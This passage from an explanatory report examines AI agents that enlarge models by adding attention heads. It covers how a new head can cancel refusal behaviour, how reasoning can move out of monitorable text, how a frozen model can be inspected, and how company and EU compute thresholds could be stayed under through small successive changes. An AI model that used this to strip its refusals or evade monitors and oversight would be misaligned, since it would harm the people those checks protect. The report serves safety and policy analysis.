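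A new head could stop a model from refusing harmful requests without changing any old head. Suppose the model refuses when the total along the refusal direction exceeds 2, and its old heads add 3. If a new head adds -1.5, the total is 1.5 and the model complies. Training on text without harmful requests wouldn't penalize this. A new head that adds to the total would instead make the model refuse harmless requests.

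Huang and colleagues spread refusal over more attention heads by switching off random heads during safety training. This protects the model's refusals against the loss of a few heads. It may help less against a new head whose output opposes refusal, because refusal depends on the heads' combined output, which the new head can reduce however many heads contribute to it.

The developer also can't reuse one model's list of refusal heads for another model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using three training methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest single effect after ordinary fine-tuning came from a head that worked against refusal. After training on written safety reasoning, the strongest effect came from a late feed-forward layer. In Gemma-2-9B, two of the three methods spread refusal fairly evenly over all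 the measured parts.

Heads that learn new facts may also learn to suppress "I don't know", and this could weaken safety refusals too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal shift behind refusals for lack of knowledge with the shift behind safety refusals in six models. At the layer where the two shifts were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean the same direction. The risk from new heads is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

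### Whether the model's reasoning stays readable

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Some architecture changes put this monitoring at risk, but adding attention heads is among the less worrying ones.

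In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and never back down, except when the model writes a token and reads it back in at the first layer. Meta's small model has 16 layers, so any computation that needs more than 16 layers in succession has to pass through written text. Adding heads doesn't change that limit, because they work alongside the old ones. Inserting layers raises it, as in *LLaMA Pro*, which went from 32 layers to 40. A model that runs the same 16 layers four times for each token can go through 64 layers in succession before it writes anything. If a model feeds its internal vector straight back to the first layer instead of writing a token, there is no fixed limit, and there may be no text to inspect.

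The number of layers only sets an upper limit, though, and a model may be working far below it. The small correction that Jin and colleagues added to Qwen3-8B let it solve much longer programs without new layers or written steps. So even if a model's depth hasn't changed, it may no longer need to write its reasoning down. The developer has to test what the model can do without written reasoning, both before and after the change.

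*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm. If the argument relies on reading a model's reasoning, it also has to establish that the model can't do serious damage without that reasoning. If a new design stops producing readable text, the roadmap proposes, as a fallback, training another model to translate the internal reasoning into words.

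*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) gives more reason for hope, though it acknowledges that models' recent gains in working without written reasoning cast doubt on monitoring that relies on it. It distinguishes three failures: the text omits the relevant information, the text contains it in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor misjudges a clear text. Moving computation out of the text causes the first failure, which a better monitor cannot fix. Training directly for monitorability improved results in several settings. It is not yet known whether these gains survive further training, which adding heads to such a model would involve.

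### New parts that a developer can switch off

Adding heads to a frozen model has one advantage for inspection over retraining all the weights. With the new heads switched off, the model is exactly the original, so all the original's test results apply. The developer can run both versions on the same prompt, and if a harmful answer disappears when the heads are off, the heads contributed to it.

The developer can also measure what the heads do to a probe's score. Heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so the score of a linear probe splits into parts:

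$$w\cdot x_{\mathrm{new}}=w\cdot x_{\mathrm{old}}+\sum_{j}w\cdot(H_jW_j^O)$$

where the sum runs over the new heads. Suppose a probe for refusal has weights (1, -0.5) and a new head adds (-0.098, 0.196), as the small head did after one training step. The head changes the score by -0.098 - 0.098 = -0.196, so it pushes slightly against refusal. Yin and colleagues scored existing heads in essentially this way.

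The split is exact only in the lowest layer that has new heads, and only if the probe reads the stream before normalisation. Above that layer, the old heads receive changed input, so their output carries part of the new heads' effect. Comparing runs of the whole model with the new heads on and off still gives their total effect.

The comparison becomes less useful as other parts of the model come to depend on the new heads. If the old weights train at the same time, they adapt to the new heads, and removing those heads leaves an untested model. Removing the first set of heads after a second set has been trained on top of it causes the same problem. Even with frozen weights, switching the heads off in the middle of a conversation doesn't fully restore the original model. The stored keys and values in higher layers still reflect the heads' effects until the server recalculates them, and the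 model's earlier replies remain in the text.

A developer should also keep an untouched copy of the original model to build inspection tools from. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises Fornasiere and colleagues' test of activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other fixation but tended to miss its own. A model that has just enlarged itself may likewise be a poor starting point for a tool meant to inspect it.

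### Can a model judge whether such a change is safe?

A model that extends itself could run most of these tests on its own. Deciding which tests matter and whether the results are good enough takes judgement, and the available evidence on models' judgement is poor. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the preferred proposal from pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing correctly in 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Almost all the models scored within the range that chance could explain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

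With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so they are a poor guide to which model judges best. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models used very little reasoning and had no web search. More effort might raise the models' scores and change some of the labels.

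The test is also about research proposals, and nobody has published an equivalent for architecture changes. Some of the judgement is easier for architecture changes, because a model can read a drop in refusals as well as a person can. The loan model is harder to judge, because its general safety score had barely moved and the problem was found only because someone thought to ask about discrimination.

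## Rules and company commitments on models that change models

A new architecture alone would rarely trigger a review if a model, or an agent acting for it, enlarged and retrained a network. Company commitments depend mainly on what the resulting model can do and how much AI speeds up research, while European guidance on modified models depends on the amount of computation used. An agent that added a few attention heads to Meta's small model would probably stay below all these thresholds, even if the retrained model no longer refused harmful requests.

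### What the companies have promised

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to take precautions when their models reach set levels of ability in AI research. The levels appear in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Company | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3, and a risk review before outside release or high-risk internal use |
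| Google, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Security level 4, and the same review |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer would have in 2024 | No deployment until the risks are low enough |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automatic, or a new model generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Safeguards during development as well |
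| Anthropic | AI dramatically accelerates AI development, for example by doubling its pace | A published risk report, with outside review as the aim |

OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the basis for managing its most serious risks and explained how its practice fits California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice.

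All five thresholds describe a large effect on research. An agent that adds heads to a small model shows some research skill, but far less than it would need to replace a team or noticeably speed up a company's progress.

Google makes a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first outside release. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Google checks for this after post-training runs by looking at the origin, size and benchmark scores of the resulting versions, among other things.

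Google compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, which isn't necessarily the previous version. This matters when a model grows in small steps. If a score rises by 3% in each of 24 steps, no single increase looks material, but the score roughly doubles overall. A comparison with a fixed starting point would show the whole increase.

The rule still depends on a rise in capability. Seth and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals. Losing refusals alone doesn't give a model new capabilities, so Google would have to detect this change through its other checks.

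Another gap is that Google requires the review of deployment risks before outside release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development. An agent with permission to edit and train models might well count as high-risk internal use once it reaches one of the thresholds. But the network it was enlarging would still be in development, so Google could wait to review that network until someone wanted to use it. OpenAI's Critical level is stricter because it requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans.

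Google's security levels may be more relevant to self-extension than its capability tests. The levels follow a scale by RAND, a research institute, and deal with protecting weights against theft and unauthorised modification. A model without write permission can't enlarge the weights its company uses. If the company grants that permission, the modification is authorised and this protection no longer applies.

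Critics worry about who decides whether a model has reached a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, says Google improved its framework but still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, hacking ability and deliberate underperformance, but not for self-improvement. The essay also objects that OpenAI never defined the safeguards required at the Critical level. This is a serious gap because a company is badly placed to define them just as its model reaches that level.

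Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't meet the safeguards for a threshold. It now relies more on reports in which it argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, it revised the threshold for automated research.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. If a company's AI agent enlarges a model, any duties therefore fall on the company.

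The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives two tests based on computation. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if

$$C_{\mathrm{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\mathrm{original}}$$

where C is training computation. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

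#### A worked example

Suppose an outside developer's agent adds one query head to each of the eight groups in every layer of Meta's small model, then trains the result on 60 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the two amounts are

$$C_{\mathrm{original}}\approx 6\times(1.23\times10^{9})\times(9\times10^{12})\approx 6.6\times10^{22}$$

$$C_{\mathrm{modification}}\approx 6\times(1.26\times10^{9})\times(6\times10^{10})\approx 4.5\times10^{20}$$

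The modification takes about 0.7% of the original computation, so the developer doesn't become a provider. For the developer to become one, the agent would have to train the enlarged model on about 2.9 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as this modification uses.

The estimate for the original model is uncertain, because a second method gives a figure eight times as large. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include one method based on the architecture, like the calculation above, and another based on the hardware. Meta reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. At a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and an assumed 40% utilisation, that comes to roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. Part of the difference probably comes from larger Llama models, which Meta ran to produce training targets for the small one.

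The modification is under 1% with either estimate. But the original model is below the 10²³ threshold by one estimate and above it by the other, so it's unclear from the arithmetic whether the original model counts as general-purpose.

#### What the threshold misses

The one-third test covers long training runs, such as doubling a network and training it on trillions of tokens, whether or not the result is dangerous, but it misses changes that take little computation. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent taught a model exact multiplication by adding 100 heads without any gradient training, which would count as almost no computation. The fine-tuning that weakened refusals in the experiments by Seth and colleagues was also far too short to meet the test.

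Because the threshold is a ratio, it also rises with the computation used to train the original model. If that was 10²⁵ operations, an outside developer could use about 3.3 × 10²⁴ more to modify the model without becoming a provider. That is 50 times the training computation of Meta's small model, by the lower estimate. If each modification counts separately, an agent could make one small enlargement after another without ever crossing the threshold.

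A modifier who crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification. The Commission expects them to document the changes and the new training data.

#### The original developer's duties

The one-third test doesn't apply to developers who modify their own models. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that further development by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. On this reading, Meta could enlarge its model and retrain it at length without becoming the provider of a second one.

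The original provider has broader duties. It must keep technical documentation of the model's architecture, training process and computation up to date throughout the model's life. Adding a single head changes the architecture, so this duty may be the only current rule that clearly covers such a change. Models under a genuinely free and open licence can be exempt.

Providers of models trained with the most computation have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also assess and reduce the risks. If a company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and later used 2 × 10²⁴ more to enlarge it, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would cross the threshold, even though the second run used only 22% as much computation as the first.

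Enforcement, including fines, began in August 2026. If a model was on the EU market before August 2025, as Meta's was, its provider has until August 2027 to comply. The rules may not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, unless the model is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

### Monitoring and outside review so far

A company that monitors its agents could notice an enlargement that no threshold covers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Probes read the model's internal activations, a second model reviews its actions, and an investigative agent looks into suspicious cases. Further automated investigation follows, and people respond to the findings.

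OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It wasn't monitoring these runs when METR began testing an earlier version of the monitoring system, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

That commitment may not cover the training of added heads, which normally learn by predicting the next token rather than from rewards. But OpenAI also monitors internal use of its agents, so the commands that enlarged the network and started the training run should pass through the same system. If the enlarged model then replaced the old one, OpenAI would have to recheck the probes' alarm thresholds, for the reasons given in the previous section.

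In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would move the review ahead of the training. But OpenAI described a full safety case as an aspiration, and a small model trained on ordinary text would again fall outside the proposal. OpenAI's December outline, *How we measure alignment* (2026), lists monitoring during training alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

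METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They found the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

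An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker with every improvement to the model, wherever the improvement comes from. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that capabilities or behaviour may change suddenly as models scale.

The review most relevant to self-extension, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came on November 5. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This fits METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. The reviewers had much more access this time, but METR cautions that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

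In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected to the small sample and wording of a survey about how staff used the models, and to an argument that did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The second objection matters more here because a threshold set at full automation would come too late if agents first made human researchers several times faster.

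### Proposals to slow the cycle down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were concerned with the speed of the whole process, which a few added attention heads would hardly affect.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, to training pipelines as well as finished models. Evaluators with that access could see a small architectural change as it happened. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff to do this, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR had. METR's willingness to publish an unwelcome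 finding about the threshold is some evidence that it isn't too close. But METR would still lack authority, and Amodei's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors works only if the evaluators have legal powers.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that lawmakers require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. It also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

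The wait is the part aimed most directly at models that build models, but it covers only large jumps, so adding heads to a model wouldn't trigger it. A long series of small enlargements might not trigger it either, unless the law compared each version with a fixed earlier one, as Google does. The power to block training could cover smaller changes, depending on how lawmakers defined risky training.

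David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that established companies are asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. This criticism has some merit for expensive requirements such as outside testing, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Exempting small modifications would reduce the burden on small developers, but it would also exempt cheap changes that remove a model's safeguards.

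Some people who want strong regulation have also criticised Anthropic's ideas. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's leaked draft bill would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

Another objection is that talk of self-improvement obscures human decisions. People still have to give an agent the access it needs to enlarge its own model, and rules could govern that access instead of the size of the change. A company could require a named person to approve any weights modified by an agent before they are used, whether the agent added one head or doubled the network.

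A rule on models that change models would not cover risky changes that people make themselves. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports on a design that OpenAI chose for efficiency. Experts fear that people will lose the ability to follow an agent's reasoning sooner because of this design, which did not require any agent to enlarge itself.
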